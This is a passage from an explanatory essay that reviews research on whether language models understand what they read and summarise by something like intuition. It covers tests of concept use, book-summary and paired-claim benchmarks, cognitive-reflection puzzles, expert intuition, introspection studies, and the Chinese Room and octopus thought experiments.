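| All models tested | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out step-by-step reasoning, hardly ever rejected its own examples. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, scored 0.03 on this measure. But DeepSeek-R1 misapplied concepts about as often as the other models, so its misunderstandings were more consistent, though no less common.

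Reasoning models were also inconsistent on some things. In a second experiment, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. On the scale where 1 means guessing, o3-mini scored 0.66, so about a third of its grades were wrong.

No people took these tests, which is a serious gap in a study about how models differ from people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply, with examples, that the models made mistakes that nobody who understood the concepts would make. This is convincing for the rhyme but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to judge whether Reddit posts showed a particular bias. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still misjudge a real case. Rhymes and syllables also depend on sound, and language models process text in written chunks, so some of the literary failures may have little to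 do with understanding the concept.

Another objection is that a correct definition alone is too weak a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required several correct classifications before a model passed, and found that this helped only modestly. However, they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right for only about a third of concepts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

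### Telling a good summary from a bad one

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by Peter West and colleagues, tested something closer to summarising. People who can write an expert answer can nearly always recognise one, but a model trained to reproduce expert text might learn to write it without learning to recognise it. West's team gave 13 language tasks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two forms, one where the model wrote an answer and one where it picked the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the tasks, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers and worse than they did at picking them.

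The summarising task used XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. When the wrong options were summaries of other articles, GPT-4 picked the right one every time. The team then made the wrong options harder to rule out by swapping up to two names or similar items in the source text for others from the same document, and having GPT-4 summarise the altered version. People remained accurate, but GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19 per cent, even though anyone who has understood an article should notice when a summary mixes up who did what.

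Comprehension may not fully explain GPT-4's choices. It was choosing between a correct summary written by a person and wrong ones it had written itself. Models tend to favour their own writing, as Claude did in Liu and colleagues' study, so GPT-4 may have chosen partly on style. The correct summaries also had faults. Joshua Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that more than 70 per cent of XSum's reference summaries contain something the article does not support.

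West's team also questioned the models about texts they had just written. For example, GPT-4 expanded a summary into an article and then had to pick the summary that matched it. People who read GPT-4's texts answered such questions better than GPT-4 did. The hypothesis is about how well people understand their own writing, but the team didn't test this and assumed they would score almost perfectly.

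Some of the errors reported in *The Generative AI Paradox* are also debatable. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house. After the friends spend years "sketching designs", one of them, Bob, draws the final plan. Asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered that the story mentions one sketch. The paper counts this as a mistake because Bob had sketched many designs over the years. But in the story the friends make the earlier sketches as a group, so GPT-4's answer is a reasonable reading.

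### Famous books

Questions about a text are a poor test of comprehension if the model already knows the answers. This is clearest with famous books, because current models can summarise many novels from the title and author alone. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries from memory with summaries from the full text for 25 classics, from the *Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*.

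GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every book five times from memory and five times from the text. When the models worked from the text, the prompt left out the title and author and told them not to use anything they already knew about the book. The same two models then acted as judges and compared each summary from memory with each one from the text, which made 25 comparisons per book. A judge gave 1 if the summary from memory was more complete, −1 if the one from the text was, and 0 for a tie, so a book's total could range from −25 to 25.

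Having the text usually helped. The average was negative for every combination of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20. But in some cases memory won:

- Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25. GPT-4.1's summaries of the same works scored between −3 and −25.
- *Ulysses* had a positive score in most combinations.
- *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 in some combinations.

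Some of these wins came from bad summaries of the text. Gemini tended to go through a book chapter by chapter, and some of its summaries of *The Divine Comedy*, which has a hundred cantos, were incomplete. Fu and colleagues offer two plausible but untested explanations for other cases. The plot of *Ulysses* may be hard to map because it is not linear, and models may lose information from the middle of a book as long as *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

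Relying on model judges is a bigger weakness. The prompt asked only which summary was more complete, so a summary could gain credit for events that never happen in the book. It also put the summary written from memory first, and order can affect models' judgements. The team read some of the summaries of the four exceptional works and generally agreed with the judges, but did not check the rest in this way.

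The main lesson holds even if the judge is poor. A detailed summary of a classic is no evidence that the model read the copy in front of it. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not a reliable safeguard, because nobody can check whether it complied. Disguising the book may not work either. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from well-known novels in which other researchers had replaced the main names. The model recognised the novels and identified the replacements.

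### Paired claims about new novels

Karpinska and colleagues therefore built their own test mainly from new books. It covers 63 novels published in 2023 or 2024, plus four classics that serve as a public sample. They recruited 23 people who had recently read novels, and these readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims. Each pair consists of a true claim and a false one about the same event or character, with as little difference between them as possible.

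The NoCha website gives an example from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character called Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The "key" is really the cure for a poison, so it doesn't open any portal. A model that searches for the passage about the key will find the words of both claims there, but it has to connect that passage with a later revelation to determine why Nusis fails.

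The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and scores a point only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. Guessing gets 25 per cent of pairs right, and a model that always answers "true" gets none. GPT-4o did best, with 55.8 per cent, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4 per cent. None of the open models did better than guessing.

The published totals also show how GPT-4o failed:

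| GPT-4o's verdicts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 344 | 56% |
| Both claims judged true | 134 | 22% |
| Both claims judged false | 124 | 20% |
| Both wrong | 15 | 2% |

GPT-4o almost never called the true claim in a pair false and the false one true. In nearly all its failures, it gave the same verdict on two claims that contradict each other. A reader with a settled idea of what happened could use it to judge both claims at once. GPT-4o seems to have judged many claims by whether they sounded right, or by whether it could find explicit support for them.

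To measure human performance, Karpinska and colleagues had other readers of six of the books check 152 claims, and these readers agreed with 97.4 per cent of the labels. GPT-4o was right on about 77 per cent of single claims, so the gap is about 20 points. People often compare the human figure with GPT-4o's 55.8 per cent instead, which makes the gap look like about 40 points, but only the human figure is for single claims.

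For 121 of the pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book was needed to decide. The six commercial models got 59.8 per cent right when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6 per cent when it took a longer passage, and 41.6 per cent when it took the whole book. They did better on historical fiction (56.4 per cent) than on fantasy and other speculative fiction (38.8 per cent), perhaps because general knowledge helps less in an invented world.

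The models sometimes labelled a claim correctly but explained it wrongly. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books that they themselves had read. Among correctly labelled claims, the explanation contained an error in 17 per cent of cases for Claude 3 Opus, 22 per cent for GPT-4o and 66 per cent for Gemini Flash 1.5.

Some failures may reflect trouble with long inputs more than poor comprehension. For four collections of short stories, the team had models judge the same claims with either the whole collection or just the relevant story to read. Claude 3 Opus did up to 44.5 points worse with the whole collection.

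The test may also become less reliable over time, because newer models may have trained on reviews and plot summaries that appeared after its novels came out in 2023 and 2024. Karpinska and colleagues planned to keep adding books for this reason. Developers can also train models on the test's format. *CLIPPER* (2025) describes a method of training models on artificial claims about books, and applies the same paired scoring to 1,000 further pairs. A higher score after such training could come from better reading or from practice at this kind of question.

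### Long texts in 2026

Newer models have largely overcome one of these difficulties, finding a specific piece of information in a long text. Xia and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of an average novel in Karpinska and colleagues' collection. The model scored 100 on MRCR, which tests retrieving one requested item from a long conversation full of similar ones. It scored only 26 on AA-LCR, which requires combining information from several parts of long documents. The models had to keep their output to about 4,000 tokens, which left little room for step-by-step reasoning and probably lowered the AA-LCR score.

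Current models can also answer questions about a chapter almost perfectly when given the chapter that contains the answer. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), a study of memory systems for long fiction, Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions correctly under this condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175 correctly, which is more informative because Opus had also adjudicated the benchmark. When a standard search system chose the passages instead, both models scored 17.6 per cent. With the study's own, more elaborate system, Opus scored 89.8 per cent and Gemini 84.1 per cent.

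These results suggest that when a current model gets a plot wrong, it more likely failed to bring the relevant passages together, at least where the answer is in a single chapter. Interpreting a story's unstated meaning is a different skill.

### What a story leaves unsaid

In the paired-claims test, models often rejected true claims because the book only implied them. In one novel, a ghost called Clover plays music to cheer up the heroine and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim describing Clover as benevolent, on the grounds that the text never explicitly says so.

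Fiction depends heavily on this kind of implied meaning, or subtext. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well summaries capture it. Nine experienced writers supplied 25 short stories that they had never published online, so that no model could have known them, and then judged summaries of their own work by GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. As a check, the team measured how well a small version of Llama 2 could predict the stories' wording. Even the most predictable story was far harder for it to predict than the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in its training data.

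The writers found faithfulness errors in more than half of each model's summaries. GPT-4 and Claude wrote excellent summaries about half the time. The models had particular trouble with subtext and with unreliable narrators, who describe events misleadingly. Scores from model judges did not match the writers' ratings, which is another reason for caution about Fu and colleagues' results.

The writers knew best what they had meant, but this also made them demanding judges. Ordinary readers might have missed the same hints, and the study includes no human summaries for comparison. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models, so newer evidence has to come from related tasks.

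One such task is spotting unreliable narrators. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. Some narrators undermine themselves, for example by admitting that they were too drunk to remember the details, while others resemble a familiar type of untrustworthy character. Identifying these narrators in texts labelled by experts proved very difficult for the six models tested. A summariser that misses the narrator's unreliability will report the narrator's version as fact, yet the text will support every sentence of the summary.

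Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested whether models could interpret allegories of historical events, like *Animal Farm*, which criticises Stalin's Soviet Union without mentioning it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the intended history in 26 per cent of the stories under the least helpful conditions and 73 per cent under the most helpful, when it was given information about the author and the reader it was role-playing. People need such context too, since a reader who had never heard of Stalin would take *Animal Farm* for a story about farm animals. But the result means that a model asked only to summarise a story may do so literally, even if it could have given a better reading. Similarly, GPT-4's plain summaries contained few inferences until Shultz and colleagues asked for them.

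The models were worse at producing subtext. In a game based on *Dixit*, a player describes a picture so that some, but not all, of the other players can identify it. GPT-5's clues were so obvious that everyone guessed the picture 75 per cent of the time. For a picture of a many-headed dragon, it offered "Too many heads of department". Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better, at 59 per cent. All the players were models, so these figures don't show how a person would have done. Ahuja and colleagues found that larger reasoning models tended to do better than smaller ones. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

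More recent results suggest that some of the difficulty remains. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 open-ended questions written by experts in linguistics and literature. The models did best on logical relations between statements. Even the strongest struggled with ambiguity, literary style, working out what a word refers to, and questions that rest on a misleading assumption.

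Foster and colleagues also compared models before and after the further training that turns them into chatbots. The models showed little of the ability the questions test before this training, and did much better afterwards. The team suggests that the training lets models use linguistic knowledge they already have. If so, a model can fail a comprehension test despite having much of the knowledge it needs. A model can also pass a test by remembering the answers.

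There is also evidence that models respond to the course of a particular story and not only to its surface. Stories tend to build in intensity, and gloomy words usually go with gloomy events, so a model could match readers' reactions using those two cues alone. *LitArc-Bench* (2026) was designed to rule this out. It collected 81 readers' emotional responses to 39 Chinese literary excerpts, some with turns that go against the cues, such as a threat that passes although the words remain dark. Three models followed the particular excerpt and caught most of the strong changes that ran against the usual build-up, but they were less reliable on the exact strength of readers' reactions.

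## Testing for intuitive judgement

A model could pass every comprehension test without being an intuitive reader, because a reader can also understand a text by working through it slowly. Psychologists study intuitive judgement partly by asking questions that immediately bring a wrong answer to mind and counting how many people give it. Researchers have since put questions of this kind to language models.

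### Tempting wrong answers

The best-known set of such questions is the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. According to Kahneman and Klein, about half the students at universities such as Harvard and Princeton give the wrong answer, as do about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones. Many people don't do the quick check that would expose the mistake.

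Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave a range of models 150 new questions modelled on this test. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the approach. In one question, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. If the rice cooker costs r dollars, then

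r + (r + 40) = 200

so 2r = 160 and the rice cooker costs $80. The tempting answer is $160, which comes from subtracting 40 from 200. But then the food processor would cost $200, and the two together $360. GPT-3 answered $160.

The other questions were about rates of work (if two cleaners clean two rooms in two hours, how long do five cleaners need for five rooms?) and about things that keep doubling in size. There were also 50 semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a false assumption. The classic example is how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it. One of the new ones was where whales have their gills. Whales have none, but GPT-3 answered that they were "just behind their blowholes".

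The version of GPT-3 in these examples, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7 per cent of the reflection questions and 72 per cent of the illusions. It answered 10.5 per cent of all 200 questions correctly, compared with 79.5 per cent for ChatGPT and 97 per cent for GPT-4. Much smaller and older models, such as GPT-2, mostly gave wrong answers of no particular kind. As models improved, human-like mistakes first became common and then nearly disappeared.

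### Knowledge, arithmetic and prompts

GPT-3 might have made these mistakes for reasons other than intuition. The original test could have been in its training data, so research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote new versions of the questions. GPT-3 could also have lacked the facts needed to spot the illusions, but when Hagendorff and Fabi asked it about those facts directly, it answered every question correctly.

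Their check on arithmetic is less convincing. When they removed the phrase "more than" from the price questions, GPT-3 got every one right. But without that phrase, the food processor costs $40 and the rice cooker costs $160. The check shows that GPT-3 could subtract, which its wrong answers to the original questions had already shown. The original question also requires halving the result, so a correct calculation that stops after the subtraction gives the tempting answer, $160.

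Hagendorff and Fabi then tried to make GPT-3 more careful:

| Version of the task | Reflection questions correct | Illusions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 5.3% | 26% |
| Multiple choice | 11.7% | 40% |
| Request to think step by step, or to check for untrue assumptions | 18% | 58% |

Worked examples helped much more. With 45 of them before each question, GPT-3 got 77.5 per cent of the whole set right, about the same as ChatGPT.

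Despite the title of their paper, Hagendorff and Fabi deny that the models have intuitions, writing that "actual cognitive ease or intuitions obviously never occur as a mechanism" inside them. They suggest that the wording of the reflection questions triggers a simple calculation. For the illusions, they point out that people rarely respond to a question by disputing it, so models have seen few examples of this in training. Both explanations are plausible, but the study looked only at the models' answers, so it did not test the claim that intuitions never occur inside them.

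### What fewer mistakes can mean

The published version of the research, by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, used a different set of questions and included 455 people. These are the results for the 150 reflection questions:

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
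| GPT-3 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Scores alone cannot show why a model has stopped giving the tempting answer. It may have lost whatever resembled human intuition. It may still have the same first impressions but correct them by reasoning. Or its first impressions may have improved, as an expert's do.

To test how much written reasoning contributed, the team told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. Before this instruction, nearly all of ChatGPT-3.5's answers and most of ChatGPT-4's had included written reasoning. With the instruction, ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95 to 88 per cent, and its share of tempting answers rose from 0 to 10 per cent. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. Written reasoning therefore explains only a small part of the improvement over GPT-3.

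Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the newer models have "well developed intuitions". They support this with an experiment in which GPT-3 learned from solved examples. Its accuracy rose from 0 to 78 per cent on price questions after 30 examples, and from 2 to 92 per cent on questions about rates of work after only two.

However, all the price questions can be solved by subtracting the known difference from the total and halving the result. The questions about rates are easier still, because the answer is always the time mentioned in the question. A model can learn these methods without getting better at noticing when a first impression is wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) say that ChatGPT's training data probably included enough similar questions for it to answer them without reasoning. They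 consider this less likely for the illusions, each of which depends on a different fact. ChatGPT-4 got 88 per cent of those right, compared with 26 per cent for people, so its improvement was not limited to puzzles with a fixed method.

Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers, uses the word more broadly. He told Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, that all a model can do is "intuit the next word in a sentence". By that definition, everything a model writes is intuitive, including its step-by-step reasoning, so a good summary is no better evidence of intuition than a bad one.

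Human-like mistakes are also less common on some other tasks. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) found that most of the models' wrong answers did not come from a known human bias. GPT-3.5 gave human-like biased answers most often, in 21.7 per cent of its responses. GPT-3's results on the reflection questions may therefore depend as much on that kind of puzzle as on the model.

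### Newer models and first impressions

Some human-like mistakes persist in more recent models. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On tasks about word frequency, all the models showed some signs of the availability heuristic, which is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A classic task of this type is to judge whether more English words start with K or have K as their third letter. On a logic puzzle that reveals confirmation bias in people, the models were significantly more accurate than the human control group, except ChatGPT in Russian.

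Models may make the word-frequency mistakes for a different reason than people do. People find it easier to think of words by their first letter. Models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they may make these mistakes because they have trouble with spelling.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested whether step-by-step reasoning can overcome a mistaken first impression. The benchmark consists of 40 real policies whose effects economists and other social scientists have measured. Some of these effects are surprising. For example, when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 answers.

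The key results come from 26 of the policies, for which the models had to say whether something would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. Asking the models to think step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points when the real effect was the obvious one, but by only 13.8 points when it was counter-intuitive. Yanjie He concludes that the models' reasoning starts from an intuitive expectation and only partly overcomes it.

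This explanation does not easily account for the answers that the models gave without reasoning. The models got 70 per cent of the counter-intuitive cases right, and the published averages imply that they got between 70 and 73 per cent of the obvious ones right. If first impressions had determined these answers, the models should have scored much higher on the obvious cases.

Another possible explanation, which the study did not test, is the wording of the questions. The models had to predict what would have happened if the policy had *not* existed, so the right answer is the opposite of the policy's effect. A model that overlooks the "not" will get an obvious case wrong. In the day-care case, a model that overlooks the "not" and also predicts that fines reduce lateness will answer "decrease", which is correct because the two mistakes cancel out. Reasoning that corrects only the misreading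 would help in obvious cases and hurt in some counter-intuitive ones, producing the same pattern.

The study is also small, with only eight counter-intuitive cases in this format. The author decided which cases were counter-intuitive, and three other people who predicted the results agreed with one another only modestly (0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.2 answered 94.5 per cent correctly in these cases, so any problem with surprising findings does not affect all recent models equally.

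The result would matter for summaries if it held up, because a model with strong expectations might report the finding it expected instead of the one in the document. But the models had no document to read, so they had to rely on what they already knew about each policy.

### When experts can trust their intuition

Trick questions reveal intuition when it leads to wrong answers, but people who call a summary intuitive mean that it succeeded. Simon's sense of intuition as recognition fits good summarising best. It describes the skill an experienced editor uses to see the main point of a report at a glance.

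Kahneman and Klein set out two conditions for acquiring such a skill. The environment must be regular, so that some cues reliably go with particular outcomes, and the learner needs long practice with quick and clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. They cite an estimate that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Picking individual shares does not meet the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could help predict it.

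Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his hunches kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so spread the disease.

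### Whether training on summaries meets the conditions

News reports and scientific papers are fairly regular environments for a summariser. They follow conventions, so a summariser can infer a good deal about a sentence's importance from its position and wording. Conversations and personal letters follow fewer conventions. Regularity is limited in any kind of text, because people disagree about what a summary should include, as Zeldes and colleagues found.

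A language model gets ample practice, because its training includes far more summaries than anyone could read. It also gets immediate and precise feedback, but only on whether it predicted a writer's words or pleased raters. Neither directly measures whether the summary gave a reader an accurate understanding of the document.

These conditions are good for learning how people write summaries and which ones raters prefer. This teaches a chatbot to find the important information only to the extent that the summaries in the training data are good and the raters can recognise a good one. If raters prefer confident overstatement, as Peters and Chin-Yee suspect, the training is what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment, because it rewards overstatement.

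People who summarise rarely get good feedback either. Someone who sums up a report for a colleague may never learn that the colleague misunderstood the report, and some pupils get by for years by copying some parts of a text and deleting others. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so a person's strong sense of what matters in a text does not prove skill. To test the claim that a chatbot matches expert intuition, researchers therefore need to compare it with people whose summaries have served their readers well.

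Skill in one task may also fail to carry over to a similar one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and give the example of auditors who are good at judging accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A model might likewise be skilled at summarising news and research papers but not the emails in a legal dispute. Its prose would probably be equally smooth in both cases, so readers could not tell from the prose that the email summaries were worse.

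A model can even outdo the people it learned from without any deeper insight. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from the results of a personality test. He then worked out a formula that predicted each clinician's diagnoses. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they weighed the evidence the same way every time, while people are inconsistent.

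Individual readers' highlights reflect personal interests and lapses of attention, which partly cancel out across a crowd. A language model trained on many people's summaries may benefit from the same averaging. This could help explain why GPT-5.4 agreed with a crowd's highlights about as well as an individual reader did in Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study. A model that has learned the average pattern can come close to the crowd's choices even if it understands the page less well than any of the readers.

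### Answers without written reasoning

Researchers often treat an answer without written reasoning as a model's equivalent of a snap judgement. Hagendorff and colleagues justify this by noting that a model produces each word in a single pass through its network and cannot go back within that pass to reconsider. To reason deliberately, it has to write down its intermediate steps and read them again, much as people use a notepad.

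The comparison is useful but imperfect. In one pass, each of a model's many layers can build on the results of the one before, so the model may take several steps towards an answer without writing any of them down. *Bongard* cites research in which models learned to reason step by step internally. Written reasoning may also make no difference to the answer, as Ren and colleagues found when they asked models to choose between training recipes.

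A further difficulty with summaries is that a chatbot can use the first sentence it writes as notes for the rest, so a summary of more than a few words is not a snap judgement in the way that a one-word answer might be.

Asking a model only to pick the most important sentence makes quick selection easier to test. In Sterner and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1, which has no built-in step-by-step reasoning, matched the level of human agreement on this task and did as well as GPT-5 on films. This suggests that models can often judge importance without much written deliberation, which makes the judgement intuitive in Kahneman's sense.

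In people, deliberate analysis can even make judgement worse. *Bongard* also cites a 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, who found that people's preferences agreed less with experts' judgements after they had analysed their reasons. If analysis affected chatbots' selections in the same way, making them list the main points first might produce worse summaries. Liu and colleagues tried something similar, and the summaries got slightly better.

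### Intuition as an engineering term

Bongard's developers, who released the model in September 2026, use the phrase "machine intuition" for quick judgement without written reasoning. A user describes a situation and supplies some questions and the possible answers. The model returns a probability for each answer and writes no text, so it cannot write out any reasoning before it answers. It typically responds to a short request in 36 milliseconds.

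Li Ding, Haidi Jin and Chen Ji, who built the model, cite Kahneman and Klein. Parts of the training resemble the conditions for expert intuition. The model first learned from about 27 million judgements, many with answers that a program could verify. It then learned to match different descriptions of the same facts. Finally, it predicted the results of actions in games and other simulated environments, and learned from what happened. This last stage raised its accuracy on a fixed set of questions about such environments from 50.6 to 64.8 per cent. On DecisionBench, a public test of 23,900 decisions, the finished model got 78 per cent right and came fourth out of 61 systems.

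A test after the first stage of this training shows how shallow a fast judgement can be. The developers reworded questions that the model had not trained on. When they turned a question into its logical opposite, the model answered correctly only 44.8 per cent of the time. A person who knows that a contract has expired can also say whether it is still in force. The second stage raised the figure to 71.1 per cent, a large improvement that still left many contradictions.

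The developers did not compare the model's mistakes with people's, so their results do not show that its intuition is human-like. They also have not yet directly tested how well it judges actions in unfamiliar environments.

In *AI Mental Models* (2026), Laurence Anthony calls one pathway of a tiny neural network "intuition" and a larger one "deliberation". The two pathways have 635 adjustable values in total. Anthony trained both to predict how people answer syllogisms, short logical arguments such as "All A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are C". On syllogisms left out of the training, the intuition pathway's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.73, and the deliberation pathway's at 0.82.

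Like the other pathway, the deliberation pathway computes its answer in one go, though with a different internal structure. It does not build alternative possibilities one after another or search for counterexamples, as a person might, so calling this a machine version of fast and slow thinking would be misleading. Anthony warns against treating a better fit to people's answers as proof that the network reasons as people do.

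### Explaining one's own choices

Experts often can't explain their intuitions. Kahneman and Klein describe intensive care nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers then questioned them about particular babies and identified a range of cues, including some not yet in the medical literature. This is a good example of tacit knowledge, because the nurses' judgements were accurate and the cues were real.

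In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position had influenced their choice, nearly all denied it.

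Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment by Norman Maier that had a similar result for problem-solving. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Everyone who had also seen a useless hint earlier said that it had helped.

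Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. Critics replied that people have access to some of the causes of their behaviour, and that part of the supporting research used unsuitable statistical tests. The stocking experiment still shows that someone can give a sincere reason for a choice and miss an important influence on it.

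The chatbots that Trienes and colleagues tested showed a mismatch that looks similar, since their summaries often left out kinds of information they had rated as important. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, the ratings might come from general ideas about what a good summary contains, while something else determines what the chatbots include.

Models pick up such general ideas from people. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025) gave the same short scenarios to people and to two versions of ChatGPT. Like the people, both versions preferred deliberate thinking to intuition, and their average ratings differed from the human ones by about half a point on an 11-point scale. The study suggests that the models learned this preference from their training text, so a model's opinions about good thinking are a poor guide to how it reaches its own answers.

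But a simpler explanation for the mismatch in summaries is that rating and summarising are different tasks. The models rated each question for a whole type of document and could call any number of questions important, whereas they summarised a particular document within a word limit. A person might sincerely believe that a study's limitations matter and still leave them out of a fifty-word summary.

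The comparison with tacit knowledge also lacks two kinds of evidence that the human studies had. Blood tests confirmed the nurses' judgements, whereas the models' selections often matched the experts' ratings poorly, so there may be less knowledge to explain. Nisbett and Wilson also knew that quality could not have decided the shoppers' choices, because the stockings were identical. Trienes and colleagues neither established what caused the models to keep or drop a point nor asked them to explain particular omissions, so their results cannot show whether a model would misreport its reasons.

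## Whether behaviour is enough, and what is found inside models

The tests described so far judge models almost entirely by what they write. Some philosophers and linguists argue that no such test could establish understanding. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) cite a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so better chatbots since then would not necessarily have changed the answers.

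Sceptics attribute much of the belief in machine understanding to the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit a machine with understanding when its language seems even slightly human. The effect is named after Eliza, a simple chatbot of the 1960s that fooled some of its users. Believers point to scores on tests of language understanding, although shortcuts have inflated some of those scores. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that statistical correlations on a vast enough scale might amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. They say that programs for playing chess and predicting the shapes of proteins seem to bring an "alien" form of intuition to these problems. A chatbot might similarly have an intuition for summaries that is nothing like a person's.

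### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, receiving questions written in Chinese. He can't read Chinese, but he follows written rules for which symbols to send back, and the rules are so good that Chinese speakers outside think he understands the language. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. It manipulates symbols by their shapes and has, in his words, "only a syntax but no semantics". His argument would be the same if the room received long reports and sent back excellent summaries.

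A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics think this assumes what it is meant to prove, because a person might carry out a process without having whatever understanding it produces.

Robert Wright replies in Nonzero that language models have something Searle's rules lacked, a map of meanings. He illustrates it with a graph that places animals by how deadly and how fast they are. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), so the rattlesnake is closer to the scorpion (a distance of about 3.2) than to the tiger (about 7.3). A language model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, in which words with related meanings end up close together. Many chatbots can also process images,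 so they can connect the word "apple" with a photograph of one.

Wright considers this fatal to Searle's argument, but Searle can answer that a language model is still a program, and that someone with enough time and paper could do its arithmetic by hand without learning what a tiger is. Searle had also considered adding a camera, and replied that its signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. Wright's point still shows that "rules for swapping symbols" is a poor description of a language model, because the model's map reflects how things in the world resemble one another.

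No program could meet Searle's standard, whatever its behaviour or internal structure, so the standard can't help distinguish a chatbot that follows a document from one that copies the opening sentences. By the working definition in the first section, a room whose answers showed how its summary should change if the facts were different would have some understanding of the report.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

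The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published another thought experiment in 2020. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

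Bender and Koller distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between the form and what a speaker wants to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle", which a person understands by connecting it to a sensation, while a model can connect it only to other words.

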